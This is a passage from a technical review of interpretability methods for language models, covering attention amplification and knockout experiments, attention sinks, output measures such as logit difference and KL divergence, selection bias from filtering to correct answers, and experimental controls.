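The effect of amplification also depends on which heads and layers it targets. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that amplifying instructions in just one layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave erratic results, often worse than leaving the model alone. This is probably the best support for Wu and colleagues' concern, since they too intervene only in selected layers. Li and colleagues tried SEKA with random directions instead of learned ones. On a task that required Qwen3-4B to replace "he" and "she" with "they", the unaltered model scored 93.1. Random directions lowered the score to 90.4 when applied only to the selected heads, and to 42.0 when applied to all heads.

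He and colleagues varied the strength of both suppression and amplification in one experiment. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a user's false claim, a passage supporting a different answer, or both. These passages were fictional, but the model's task was to follow the passage whenever there was one. Before answering, the model picked out the words that expressed the user's opinion and those that gave relevant information. The intervention then suppressed the opinion and amplified the information. In layers of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, that have no softmax attention, the intervention changed how strongly each token entered the layer's running state.

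This reduced the share of answers that adopted the false claim from 24.5% to 6.0% and raised the share that followed the passage from 50.5% to 60.2%. Applying the same changes to equal numbers of random tokens gave shares of 30.2% and 42.0%, both worse than no intervention, so the benefit came from the choice of tokens and not from disturbing attention in general.

Both suppression and amplification did harm when they were too strong. The method normally multiplies the odds of the user's opinion by 0.3. Removing the opinion completely cut the adoption of false claims further, to 1.9%. But when the user's claim was correct, accuracy fell to 92.9%, compared with 97.8% at the normal setting and 97.3% in the unaltered model. In prompts that contained both a false claim and a passage, amplifying the passage more strongly raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 58.2% to 62.1%,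 but it also raised the share that adopted the claim from 5.5% to 9.9%.

None of these studies repeats the *LayerCake* experiment with the sign reversed. A fair test would amplify and suppress the same classes in the same layers of LLaMA 2, with strengths chosen so that both shift the same amount of attention weight. The existing results suggest that damage depends mainly on how strong an intervention is, which tokens it targets and where it is applied. They give no reason to assume that suppression is safe, particularly when it removes a class that receives most of a head's attention.

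### Scaling attention to the first token up and down

*ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) both raises and lowers the attention to the first token. This token often receives a large share of the attention whatever the prompt contains, for reasons the next section explains. The method multiplies the token's attention weight by a factor γ and renormalises, which is the same as adding log γ to its attention logits.

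The other tokens keep their relative proportions, but the differences between their weights shrink or grow. If the first token starts with weight w, renormalising divides each difference by 1 + (γ − 1)w. For a w of 0.70, a γ of 1.5 makes the differences 26% smaller and a γ of 0.6 makes them 39% larger. For a w of 0.05, the same factors change them by about 2%. Han and colleagues prove that, for given differences, the change increases with w.

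Researchers scaled attention to the first token of the prompt by the same factor in all heads and layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then repeated the experiment with the second, third, middle and last tokens. Scaling the first token gave the largest and most consistent improvements, but the best direction depended on the task. Amplifying it improved classification of film reviews as positive or negative, while suppressing it improved performance on yes/no questions about a passage and on a test of logical reasoning.

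Han and colleagues suggest that amplification evens out attention to the rest of the text, which helps when a model attends too much to one negative word in a positive review. Suppression sharpens attention, which could help a model find the relevant sentence in a long passage. This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of attention, but the accuracy scores alone cannot confirm it.

Scaling the first token separately in layers 1–10, 11–21 and 22–31 produced similar accuracy trends, but the early and middle layers usually had more effect than the late ones. Scaling all the layers together typically worked best. Heads differed more than layers did, and applying a γ of 1.5 to one head at a time improved accuracy for some heads but not others. On the film review task, more heads benefited from amplification, while on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more did not.

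Changing all the heads at once can therefore average out opposite effects. On both tasks, scaling only one of the two groups of heads worked better than scaling them all. The full ZeroTuning method uses labelled examples to sort the heads and choose γ. On seven classification datasets, it raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11.7 percentage points, from 59.6%.

In Llama models, the first token is the same marker in every prompt and has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it cannot contain information about the text that follows. Changing the attention to it can help only by redistributing attention among the other tokens, or by changing how much of a fixed vector the head adds to its output. A large response to amplification or suppression is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the information in a token.

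### What each direction can establish

Suppression tests whether a model needs to attend to a token class at the chosen layers, while amplification tests whether attending to that class more would change the output. Amplification reveals less about how the model normally works because it creates an attention pattern that the model did not produce itself. PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's preference for new facts from 58.5% to 99.6%, which showed that the model could use the new fact in the prompt. Finding out how much the original 58.5% depended on attending to the new fact would require suppressing that attention.

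Running both experiments on the same class, layers and reading position can give four main patterns.

| Effect of suppression on the answer's probability | Effect of amplification | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The answer depends on how much the model attends to the class |
| Falls | Hardly changes | The model needs the class but gains nothing from more attention to it, or the class already has most of the weight |
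| Hardly changes | Rises or falls | The model can respond to the class but does not depend on this attention, perhaps because the information also arrives by another route |
| Falls | Falls | Either change may simply be disturbing the model |

If either suppression or amplification raises the answer's probability and the other lowers it, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. General damage to the model would tend to lower the probability in both experiments, so it cannot easily explain opposite effects.

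Opposite effects from suppression and amplification are informative only when the strength b is large enough that the effects could have turned out otherwise. A very small b changes the output almost in proportion to b, so reversing its sign nearly always reverses the effect, whatever the cause. It is best to test several values of b and report how much attention weight each one moved in each direction, since the same b can move 0.43 of a head's attention in one direction and 0.089 in the other.

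Opposite effects also do not rule out renormalisation as the cause. In the invented head, the opening marker produced opposite effects even though its value was zero. One check is to multiply the class's weights after the softmax without renormalising, which works like zeroing but can amplify as well as suppress. The head's output then changes by (e^b − 1)wv, where v is again the average value of the class, so changing the marker's weight has no effect. If the answer's probability still falls under suppression and rises under amplification, redistribution within the altered heads cannot explain this.

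## Attention sinks: why hiding the first token or punctuation is a special case

The first token of a prompt often receives most of a head's attention, even when it is the same marker in every prompt and so carries no information about the text. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define attention sinks as tokens that receive very large attention weights despite having very little content. In language models, sinks are mostly initial tokens, but words with little meaning and delimiters such as punctuation marks can also become sinks.

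*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the start token in a typical prompt. The share of heads whose average weight on that token was at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8B version of the model, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. Hiding the start token therefore moves far more attention than hiding a word like "Japan", and the answer can change even though the model has lost no information about the question.

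### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Many heads are useful only at certain positions. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head always has to attend to something. Attending to the start token adds almost nothing to the residual stream because its value vector is the smallest in the text. The apostrophe has the largest value vector. The first token is also a convenient target because every later position can attend to it, as *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes.

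Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that one task of this kind requires an attention sink. Each sequence has a start token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a model with one attention layer solves the task almost perfectly, but some non-trigger position puts much of its attention on ordinary tokens. The output at that position must be close to zero, and Ran-Milo shows that this forces the values of those tokens to be close to zero too. The trigger position uses the same values, so it could no longer output their average. The model must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position.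 For models with several layers, the result guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. With ReLU attention, whose weights do not have to sum to one, a model can solve the task without giving the start token any weight.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink in GPT-2 to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's transformation of the position signal, and the structure of the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of these weakened the sink, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Other models lack one or another of these components but still have sinks, so the mechanism must differ between architectures.

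### What happens when a sink disappears

If a sink has weight w and a value of exactly zero, the head's output is (1 − w)r, where r is again the weighted average value of the other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − w as an implicit gate on how much the head adds to the residual stream. If w is 0.95, the gate is almost closed, at 0.05.

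When the sink is masked, the head's output becomes r, 20 times as large as before, although the sink itself contributed nothing. A knockout usually masks the sink for every head in a layer. If the start token's values were exactly zero in Llama 3.1 8B, masking it in every layer would multiply the outputs of nearly half the heads by about five or more at the altered attention step. This is a likely reason hiding the subject did less damage in Geva and colleagues' experiments when they left the first token visible.

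Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from this kind of unwanted mixing. Every attention layer averages information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. They call this over-mixing. To see how a sink limits it, consider how strongly a small change to token i can affect the final vector at position j. Information can travel from i to j along many paths, moving to a later position or staying where it is at each layer. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit of the form

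effect of i on j ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all paths of the product of the attention weights along the path)

Here L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. The weights are summed over all heads, with a small extra term for staying at the same position. When a sink receives most of the attention, the weights along the other paths shrink, and so does the limit. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how changing a token affects attention.

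To test the idea in Gemma 7B, they changed "the greatest writer in the English language" to "the best writer" in a passage about Shakespeare. They measured how much this changed the vectors at the other positions, with and without the start token in the prompt. Without the start token, the change spread much more strongly, and the attention patterns of the four heads they plotted became much more even.

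In this experiment they dropped the start token from the prompt rather than masking attention to it. The passage's first word then moves into first position, where it might become a sink itself. The result therefore supports the over-mixing account but doesn't measure exactly what an attention knockout would do.

A second experiment shows how much the effect of removing the start token depends on training. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters, some with a start token fixed in first position and some without, and tested both kinds with and without the token. The table shows the number of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.3, and the loss averaged over all next-token predictions.

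| Start token in training | Start token in the test | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | Present | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first | Absent | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Not fixed | Present | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Not fixed | Absent | 65.15% | 2.70 |

The models without a fixed start token use whatever token comes first as a sink, so dropping the start token barely worsens their predictions. The models that always had the start token lose their sink, and their typical probability for the correct next token falls from about 6.8% to 0.05%. Lost content cannot explain this drop, because the start token was the same in every text. Over-mixing may not explain all of it either, since these models had never encountered a text without the start token.

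Hiding a sink can also create a new one. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that when a vision transformer's sinks were masked one after another, other tokens became sinks in their place. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right, seem to tolerate losing their sinks better. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* cites a study in which masking their main sinks caused only minor drops in performance.

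### The sink's own value also matters

So far we have assumed that the sink's value vector is zero or negligible. If so, zeroing the sink's attention weight after the softmax should change nothing, and only masking should do damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) tested this in *Contribution Weights* by shrinking the start token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves the attention weights in the altered layer unchanged. On 128 educational web texts of 1,024 tokens each, the model's perplexity rose as they shrank the vector further, meaning that it predicted the text less well.

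Their explanation depends on the direction of the value vectors. The values of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, while the start token's value points slightly the other way, with a similarity of about −0.2. A head that mostly attends to the sink still gives many other tokens a little weight. These small contributions add up along the shared direction, and the sink's value partly cancels them.

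A head's output can therefore be closest to zero when the sink has less than all of the attention. Suppose the sink's value is −1 and the other tokens' average value is 4. With a weight of 0.8 on the sink, the contributions are −0.8 and 0.8, which sum to zero. With all the weight on the sink, the output would be −1.

Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on question-answering and other benchmarks, and their results suggest which heads depend on the sink's value. When they set the first token's value to zero in all heads of Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 75.4 to 50.3, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, hardly changed. They describe the overall loss as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point drop on MMLU. The larger Qwen3-14B lost only about four points on MMLU.

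Zeroing the first token's value only in heads that gave that token an average weight above 0.75 left Qwen3-8B's MMLU score at its normal 75.5. The damage therefore came from the heads that attend to the first token less. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the vector across whole layers rather than in selected heads, so those heads may also account for the rise in perplexity they measured.

In models with a fixed start token, the sink's value is the same in every prompt. A model can therefore depend on it without getting any information from it, much as the robot model did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

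### Why models can lose the heads that attend to the start token

Sinks are important, but *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that the heads that attend to them are not. The researchers removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head that attended mostly to the start token consistently made little difference, while removing other heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

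They then pruned the heads with the highest average weight on the start token, leaving the first and last layers alone. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.673 to 0.631, but its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. On GSM8K, which requires the model to write out an answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 31.7% at a ratio of 12.5%. Pruning therefore does little harm when it removes a single head or when the test is multiple-choice, but it can do much more when the model has to write out an answer.

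Removing a head and masking its sink have almost opposite effects. Removing the head sets its output to zero, which is close to what it was already producing, while masking the sink makes it add the full average of the other tokens' values to the residual stream. The table compares these interventions for two invented heads that give the sink a weight of 0.8 and whose other tokens have an average value of 4.

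| Intervention | Output if the sink's value is 0 | Output if the sink's value is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 |
| Remove the head | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the sink's weight | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mask the sink | 4 | 4 |

A model can thus do without many of these heads and still depend on the sink that keeps them quiet.

But a large weight on the first token does not reliably show that a head is inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways to identify inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they chose which heads to switch off, set those heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of normal. The best criterion for most models was the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer. Relying on attention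 to the first token would have missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of the total, partly because a head can also produce a small output by attending to several tokens with small values.

The opposite mistake also happens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, found that removing one head with a sink score of 0.70 raised overall performance by 0.7%, while removing others with similar scores made the model worse. A head's role can also change with the input. Ran-Milo describes a head that earlier researchers had identified in Llama 2 7B. It attends to the first token in Wikipedia text but spreads its attention widely in computer code.

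### Punctuation: part sink, part storage

Punctuation marks can be sinks, but unlike a start token, they come after other text. Fu and colleagues point out that they often gather context from that text, so one cannot treat them simply as places for spare attention. Hiding them may both remove content and redistribute attention.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much three models rely on full stops and question marks. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", whose answers were true, false or unknown. All three models reached at least 93% accuracy.

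They replaced the hidden states (the residual stream vectors) at the punctuation positions with zeros, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, they counted punctuation as necessary at that layer. In a second test, they kept only the punctuation states and set all the others to zero. If accuracy stayed high, they counted punctuation as sufficient.

| Model | Layers | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
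|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 24 | 1 |
| Gemma | Not compared as a share | 0 |

In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at three layers but was not necessary at any of them. A result from GPT-2 therefore does not reliably show what punctuation does in other models.

These tests set a hidden state to zero, whereas masking attention leaves the state intact. Zeroing erases everything the position has collected, including what it would pass on to its own later layers. The position also remains in the softmax, so it can still take a share of the attention.

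The difference matters most for the question mark. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. It is also the last token of the puzzle, where the model normally forms its answer. By the late layers, that position's residual stream may already contain most of the answer, so erasing it would ruin the result even if the token were an ordinary word. An attention knockout that hides the question mark from later positions would test something else.

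The results for full stops are more informative about punctuation itself. In GPT-2, full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient there. Chauhan and colleagues also copied the state at the first full stop from one puzzle into another, then asked about the sentence before that full stop in the first puzzle. If the answer followed the copied state, the full stop must have carried information about its sentence. In GPT-2, the answer followed the copied state most often at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate jumped from about 20% to about 60% at the same layer, then fell back. In Gemma, copying had little effect at any layer. At least in the first two models, full stops hold content that a knockout could hide.

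Another result looks more like unwanted mixing. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token with a non-zero state. Chauhan and colleagues kept the full stops at zero and found that accuracy fell as they restored more of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. They suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark.

Some tokens become sinks only partway through a model. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, followed tokens with little meaning through the layers of DeepSeek-14B as it solved competition maths problems. These tokens behaved normally up to layer 22. The feed-forward part of that layer then turned their vectors to point in the same direction as the start token's and made them much larger, and they acted as sinks in later layers. Such secondary sinks lasted 2 to 22 layers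 and appeared around the depth where the start token's share of attention was lowest.

Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in several Qwen models, but not in every family they examined, and small base models had few or none. In a layer sweep, hiding the same token can therefore be an ordinary knockout in one window of layers but remove a sink in the next. A sudden effect in the middle layers might then reflect the token's new role as a sink rather than the model using its content there.

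### Models with built-in sinks

Some newer models have an explicit replacement for the first-token sink. GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, adds a learned number c for each head to the softmax's denominator:

w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i) + exp c]

The extra term has no value vector, so attention assigned to it adds nothing to the head's output. The weights on real tokens sum to less than one, so a head can keep them all near zero instead of putting the excess on the first token.

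Masking a token with weight w still multiplies the other weights by 1/(1 − w), including the built-in sink's weight. But if the built-in sink has taken over from the first token, the first token's w is small and hiding it moves little attention. Some of the freed weight also goes to the built-in sink, which has no value vector and so adds nothing to the output. The usual check that the remaining weights sum to one after masking must include the sink's weight, or it will report a false error.

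Gated attention instead computes a number between zero and one from the vector at the reading position and multiplies the head's output by it. This lets a head reduce its output whatever its attention weights are. The effect of masking shrinks by the same factor, so with a gate of 0.05, only a twentieth of the change in the head's output reaches the rest of the model. A mask does not change the gate in its own layer, because that gate depends on the vector entering the layer, but it can change gates in later layers.

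Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an experiment with a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. When the heads shared one gate value, the share was still 30.1%. Rizwan and colleagues did not see this effect in their own models, but these had only about a million parameters.

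The first token may still act as a sink in a model that has a built-in one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing a learned sink like that of GPT-OSS, which absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design left the learned sink out. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has a learned sink. It is therefore worth measuring how much attention the first token receives in any model before hiding that token.

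### Test the sinks separately

When a token class contains a sink, the safest approach is to separate the sink from the rest of the class and hide each on its own. Suppose a head gives the opening marker a weight of 0.80, all other punctuation 0.05 and the remaining tokens 0.15. Masking then has these effects:

| Hidden tokens | Weight on the marker | Weight on other punctuation | Weight on the remaining tokens |
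|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other punctuation | 0.84 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Marker | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Marker and other punctuation | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Hiding the whole class multiplies the attention to the remaining tokens by almost seven, and nearly all of this increase comes from hiding the marker. A researcher who ran only that test could easily attribute an effect to commas and full stops that they did not cause. Hiding only the other punctuation is a much cleaner test, because the marker absorbs most of the freed attention and the remaining tokens gain very little.

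To find the sinks, Fu and colleagues suggest looking for tokens with a large attention weight and a small value vector. Wong and colleagues compare each token's hidden state with that of the start token at the same layer and count it as a sink if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.95. Either check has to cover every layer in the window, since a token can become a sink halfway through the model. It should also include the chat template, because in DeepSeek-14B two template tokens directly after the start token were sinks from the same early layer onward.

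If hiding the marker alone does as much damage as hiding the whole class, the result provides little evidence about the role of punctuation. Zeroing the marker's weight in the same layers then helps to find the cause. Little damage from zeroing suggests that hiding did harm by redistributing attention, while similar damage from both suggests that the model depends on the marker's constant contribution. Damage from zeroing is harder to interpret for a full stop that is also a sink, because the lost value may contain information about the preceding sentence. Replacing that value with one from a full stop in an unrelated text would keep a typical contribution while removing the information specific to the prompt.

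## Measuring the effect and ruling out other explanations

A knockout produces a second set of output probabilities to compare with the normal ones. The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure used, and even a large effect may have a cause other than the loss of the hidden tokens' information.

### Five measures that can disagree

Suppose that a model, when asked for Japan's most popular sport, normally gives "Baseball" a probability of 0.60, "Sumo" 0.30, and the rest of its vocabulary a combined 0.10. The table shows three hypothetical knockouts.

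| Run | "Baseball" | "Sumo" | All other tokens | Logit difference | KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | "Baseball" |
| Knockout A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.09 | "Sumo" |
| Knockout B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | "Baseball" |
| Knockout C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.48 | 0.41 | "Baseball" |

The change in the answer's probability is the easiest measure to understand. Another measure, the logit difference, compares two candidate answers. Just before the final softmax, the model computes a score, called the output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The output logit of "Baseball" minus that of "Sumo" equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 in the normal run.

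KL divergence compares the two full distributions. If P(t) is the normal probability of token t and Q(t) is its probability under the knockout, then

KL = sum over all tokens t of P(t) · ln[P(t) / Q(t)]

The result is zero if nothing changed and positive whether the change helped or harmed the answer. The values in the table are based on the assumption that the other tokens keep their proportions. Task accuracy, the fourth measure, depends only on whether the top answer is right.

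Only knockout A changed accuracy, but it had the smallest effect of the three by KL divergence. Knockout B halved the probabilities of both "Baseball" and "Sumo", so the logit difference between them stayed the same. This could happen if the model used the hidden tokens to work out that the answer should be a sport, but not which one. Knockout C left the probability of "Baseball" unchanged but made the model favour it over "Sumo" much more strongly.

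The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to an output logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Lowering the answer's logit by 2 takes a probability of 0.70 down to 0.24, but one of 0.99 only to 0.93. The same drop in logit therefore looks bigger on questions where the model was less certain. In an extreme case from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a rise of 9.22 in the output logit, but changes the probability by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01.

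*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that the choice of measure affected which tokens seemed to matter. The experiment added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL one token at a time. The total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

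Accuracy can stay the same even when an intervention has a large effect. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between the two names on such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. An intervention could halve the difference in every sentence without changing any of the model's answers.

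Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. In knockout experiments, however, general damage tends to even out the output, which shrinks the logit difference just as losing the relevant information would, so each candidate's own probability is worth checking too. *Test, then Route* (2026), which copies internal states between prompts with two permitted answers, counts a changed answer only if the two answers' combined probability is still at least 0.30.

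A fifth approach is to sort the outputs into kinds of error, as He and colleagues did for name copying. If a knockout mostly produces garbled text, we learn little about where the model reads the name. We learn much more if the model instead gives another correct name for the same person.

### Testing only questions the model answers correctly

Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that their models completed correctly, and several later studies did the same. This filter is reasonable because a model that can't complete a prompt correctly already gives the right answer a low probability, which cannot fall much further. But the filter also biases the results in two ways.

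When a test includes only questions the model originally answered correctly, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a random disturbance spoils six of those answers but happens to correct six others. Accuracy over all the questions stays at 60%, but accuracy on the filtered set falls to 90%. *Back to the Question* (2026) has the reverse problem. It studies errors that distracting images cause in a vision-language model, and scores each knockout by the share of these errors it corrects. Because every answer in the set starts out wrong, a random disturbance can only raise the score.

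The other bias arises if the intervention affects correctly answered questions differently from the rest. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this for tests of written reasoning, which change a step in the reasoning and check whether the final answer changes as it should. Let A be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The average of A among the correct answers is E[AC]/P(C = 1), where E stands for the average over all answers. Subtracting the overall average gives

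gap = E[AC]/P(C = 1) − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when A and C tend to be 1 together. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, testing only GLM-5.3's correct answers raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan also found a positive gap in the three other model deployments they tested. Differences in the number of operations, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of the GLM-5.3 gap, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

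The formula is plain algebra, so it also holds when A measures the effect of an attention knockout, although the gap could then be larger, smaller or negative. A related experiment suggests that filtering changes the size of an effect more than its location. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) copied internal states between runs of the language model Alpaca and measured how often the output changed as a proposed mechanism predicted. At the best location, this happened 88% of the time on inputs that Alpaca answered correctly and 71% on inputs it got wrong. The pattern across layers and positions was similar to the main results, with a correlation of 0.99 for the correctly answered inputs and 0.84 for the others.

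The simplest remedy is to report results for all questions alongside results for those the model answers correctly. Another is to measure the change in whatever answer the model normally gives, right or wrong, which requires no filtering.

### Controls and what each one rules out

Each control below targets a different alternative explanation.

| Control | Result that supports the original finding | Explanation it argues against |
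|---|---|---|
| Hide the same number of random tokens | Much smaller effect | Hiding any tokens in this number does the damage |
| Hide other tokens with the same total attention weight | Much smaller effect | Moving this much attention does the damage |
| Hide the same tokens at other layers | Much smaller effect | Hiding these tokens does equal damage at any depth |
| Hide the tokens with and without renormalisation | Similar effects | The rescaling, or the missing weight, does the damage |
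| Restore the affected attention | The normal answer returns | General damage explains the failure |

Matching only the number of tokens can make the control too weak. In the invented head from earlier, "Japan" has a weight of 0.15 and "popular" only 0.05, so masking "popular" as a control moves a third as much attention. "Sport" and "popular" together also have a weight of 0.15. Masking both multiplies the remaining weights by 1.18, just as masking "Japan" does, but lowers the head's output by only 0.34, compared with 0.81 for "Japan". Since both masks move the same amount of attention, the difference must come from the tokens' values.

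In a real model, no set of tokens will match the hidden class in every head, so matching the average weight over the altered heads and layers is a reasonable compromise. The control also needs many random sets, because their effects can vary widely, as the 20 random selections did in Wang and colleagues' study of label words.

The measured effect should be compared with the effect of the random sets, which may not be zero. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) tests a method that changes how strongly a vision-language model draws on image tokens, to reduce its mistakes about how objects relate to each other. One control changed the same number of random tokens, and another made random changes of the same size. Both controls modestly improved the model's score, but less than the method did.

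Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, needed a random control to interpret a drop in attention. Small models that received each token's paragraph number as part of its position attended less across paragraph boundaries. Attention also dropped in models trained with equally frequent random boundaries, so the drop alone did not show sensitivity to paragraphs. Only the depth of the drop distinguished real paragraphs from random ones, and the difference was clear in only two of the three text collections.

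A study can also vary how useful the hidden tokens are for the task. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) suppresses chosen heads' attention to an image while the model answers a multiple-choice question. The score is the drop in probability when the image contains the right answer, minus the drop when it shows something unrelated. The main set of heads scored 0.125. Attention-sink heads, heads that mostly attend to text, whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads all scored between −0.001 and 0.025. The drop for unrelated images was close to zero, so subtracting it changed little, and most of the evidence comes from the comparison with other heads.

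As a control, Khan and colleagues block other kinds of connection in the same layers, such as those from a marker to the question instead of to its option's name. This control has the same limitation as hiding the same tokens at other layers. If the control connections carry nothing the model needs, a small effect shows that blocking them is harmless, but not that the original knockout had no side effects.

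Undoing the cut just brings back the normal run, so restoring attention is informative only if the researcher restores something else. In the name-copying study, He and colleagues restored a different connection, which the cut had weakened indirectly. The recovery showed that the cut had done its damage by weakening that connection.

### The objection that the altered model is in an unfamiliar state

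Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that removing part of a model's computation can create internal states that no input could produce. Training does not prepare the model for such states, so its failure may reveal little about how it normally works. Suppressing attention to one token class at a few layers may well create such a state.

*Towards Best Practices* contains some evidence that interventions can do this sort of damage. In the sentence about John and Mary, certain heads of GPT-2 small normally attend from the last position to "Mary" with a weight of 0.58 and copy the name. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 to 0.21). One would also expect this if the noise had only removed the information about which name appeared twice, so a second test gives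 stronger evidence. With the noise, restoring the heads that guide this attention recovered only 0.49 of the normal logit difference. When the researchers instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which leaves an ordinary sentence, restoring the same heads recovered all of it (1.04).

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often push internal states outside their normal range. This shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is pernicious if it triggers a route the model never normally uses yet still produces the expected behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers have no ground truth in a real network for determining which interventions succeed for the right reason.

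For attention masking, the strength of this objection depends on how much attention the hidden tokens received before masking. Heads routinely give many tokens almost no attention, so hiding one of these leaves a head in a fairly ordinary state. Hiding an attention sink is a much bigger departure from normal.

A good reply is to replace the information instead of removing it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's internal states and repeats its main tests with average values. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using states from a similar prompt in most situations. To adapt this to attention, a researcher could run the question with "Brazil" in place of "Japan" and save the keys and values at that word in the chosen layers. The researcher would then run the original prompt with the last position using the saved keys and values in place of those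 for "Japan". If the answer changed to "Football", the model must have read the country in those layers, since general damage would be unlikely to produce the right sport for Brazil.

Replacement tests only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts contain a country name and a question about sport, so the test could not show where the model reads either of these shared features. Suppression is broader but harder to interpret, and the two methods work well together.

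### The objection that later layers compensate

A knockout can also do misleadingly little damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers now call this self-repair.

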